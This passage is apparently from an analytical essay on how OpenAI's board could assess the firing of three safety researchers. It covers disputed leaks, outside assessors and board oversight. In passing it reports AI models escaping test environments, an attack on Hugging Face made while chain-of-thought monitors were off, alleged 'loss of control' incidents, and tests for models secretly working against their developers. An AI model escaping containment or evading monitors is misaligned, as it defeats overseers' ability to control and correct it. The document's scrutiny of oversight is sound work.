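Their admissions are more useful. Korbak does not dispute using disappearing messages and calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Wang admits she opened a sensitive email addressed to an executive. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove that access, and that she reported the mistake immediately. Wang says the company gave this as the reason for her dismissal, but its spokeswoman told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. The spokeswoman also said that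 using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. Given these concessions, most of the case against the three rests on conduct that OpenAI has not described.

Suppose a director initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a given researcher leaked secrets. If 90% of leakers in such jobs use disappearing messages and 60% of innocent people do too, learning that the researcher uses them should raise that chance only to about 14%. The lost messages might also have contained evidence that would clear an innocent researcher.

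All three worked on safety, which looks suspicious but could also have resulted from honest enforcement. Someone whose job includes talking to outside investigators has many more chances to break a rule about sharing information than someone who fixes the payroll software. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to guard its designs, whether or not it wanted to silence anyone. Even Anthropic, which promised METR "employee-like access", bars its staff from sharing model architectures with the group.

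On the other hand, the researchers had been campaigning against designs that would hide a model's reasoning. An executive who wanted to build such a model would have found the company easier to run without them. Korbak believes he was fired because of his warnings. Balesni is less certain, and part of him wishes that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Directors who compare only the two sides' interests could easily overlook this possibility, because a tired investigator can make a mistake without having anything to gain.

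Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), explained that California protects whistleblowers who report internally or to the government, but not those who disclose information to private groups or the press. If the researchers did share secrets with a safety organisation, OpenAI could probably dismiss them lawfully. It could also have wanted them gone for other reasons, so the law doesn't settle the question of motive either.

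A director could act on the researchers' warning without deciding who was honest about the dismissals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile", and in November Brockman said it might become less effective as models do more computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Both men help run the company that built Astra, so they gain nothing obvious by admitting this. Whatever it thinks of Signal, the committee could ask how much harder the next model will be to monitor and require a test.

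### What only records could settle

| Question | Researchers' account | OpenAI's public account | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak break the rules in talking to METR? | He followed the policy as it stood, and talking to METR was his job | Not specified; all three broke information policies | The policies in force that summer and the investigators' report |
| Did Balesni share secrets with Greenblatt? | He had permission and removed sensitive details | Not specified | The permission and the exact text he sent |
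| Why did OpenAI dismiss Wang? | The company cited an email she had opened by mistake | The access itself was not a problem | Her requests to the IT department, the mailbox log and the written grounds for dismissal |
| Did their criticism play a part? | Korbak believes it did | No | Messages between the people who made the decision |

Directors should also ask what happened to the other employees whom the investigators questioned. Retaliation is more likely if OpenAI kept people who had done the same things but had never criticised it, and less likely if it dismissed product engineers for similar breaches. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That earlier case doesn't settle the matter, because two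 similar disputes could mean either that OpenAI punishes critics or that it enforces the same rule consistently.

Balesni says he discussed his proposal for limits on unmonitorable designs with a board member and a senior executive, so at least one director may already have some of the evidence. That director could tell her colleagues how open Balesni had been about his work. But she would also be a witness with a reason to remember that she approved nothing improper, so someone else should judge that part of the case.

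In a letter dated 29 October, twenty Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the letter also described a warning from two employees, who had told executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

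The public learned of that conversation third-hand, through a New York Times report that the lawmakers cited. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has since admitted that nothing was monitoring the models' chains of thought during the tests that led to the attack, so the employees were right about something important, at least in this case. A board could have tested their claim without discounting anyone's word by asking an engineer to show whether the monitors were running. The public does not know whether the Safety and Security Committee heard the warning, or whether anyone told it about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments.

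### The promised assessors

On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo would test whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce would review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave. Goodfire would study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

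This gives directors sources outside the company, but OpenAI controls much of what those sources can see. It often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that nobody has yet set standards for such work, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

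The dismissed researchers saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They had predicted roughly this in October, when they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to limit outside access. But Balesni, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also recalled that in the week he left, auditors were already bargaining for small improvements to access that sounded nowhere near employee-like. If his account is accurate, at least some of the limits were under discussion before the dismissals, so the narrow terms are poor evidence that OpenAI dismissed anyone to obtain them.

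According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and may describe publicly what limited its work. The team cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a useful protection. Suppose OpenAI refused 60% of the time when a claim pointed to real danger and 20% of the time when it was merely confidential. A refusal would then triple the odds that the claim pointed to real danger, even if the claim stayed secret.

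The assessors have their own interests, since any of them may want more work from OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Giving up that much money is some evidence of independence, although Goodfire's founders may have expected the company to become worth more. A more serious gap, Mowshowitz notes, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Directors depend on executives' word more for this than for any other question.

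### What the board has explained

The Safety and Security Committee does not appear to have answered the researchers' letter publicly. It may have replied in private or read the whole investigation file, but outsiders cannot know. If current employees are afraid, its silence also does harm. Wang worried that they would not "tell the auditors what's really going on", and if the committee then heard few complaints, it could easily take that as good news.

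The best sworn evidence about the committee is still Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He described the two formal requests for delay and said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. As chair, Kolter has a reason to describe the committee as effective, though lying under oath would be risky. His testimony doesn't show whether executives accept the committee's judgement or whether it has only asked for delays they could easily tolerate. The dates and reasons for those delays are not public.

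OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors of its for-profit company to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. Nobody can check compliance without knowing how the directors reached their decisions. Nearly all of them also sit on the nonprofit's board, which is supposed to oversee the company. Two directors who joined both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain thinks may create conflicts of interest. The agreements also called for a second director, in addition to Kolter, who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September appears to fill that place.

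Pressure on the directors grew in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the assessors, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI disputes the allegations. A state trying to win a case has a reason to describe events harshly, but a lawsuit can also reveal internal documents that the company would not publish voluntarily.

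The same month, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that in August Brockman told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending after eight months. If cybersecurity becomes a larger part of OpenAI's business, restricting what its models can do in that field will cost the company more revenue, and directors should check Brockman's reassurances about those models more closely. They should also weigh evidence in his favor. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported him saying that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August. That would have taken many engineers away from other work, and the board can confirm the move from staffing records.

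In 2023 the directors acted on their distrust without showing the public the grounds for it, and gave way when the staff threatened to leave. In 2026 the public has the researchers' letter and the company's reply, but no account of how the directors weighed them. The committee could provide part of that account without revealing trade secrets by saying whether it read the evidence behind the dismissals, whether it spoke to the three researchers, and whether it has seen a test of how well people can monitor the next model.
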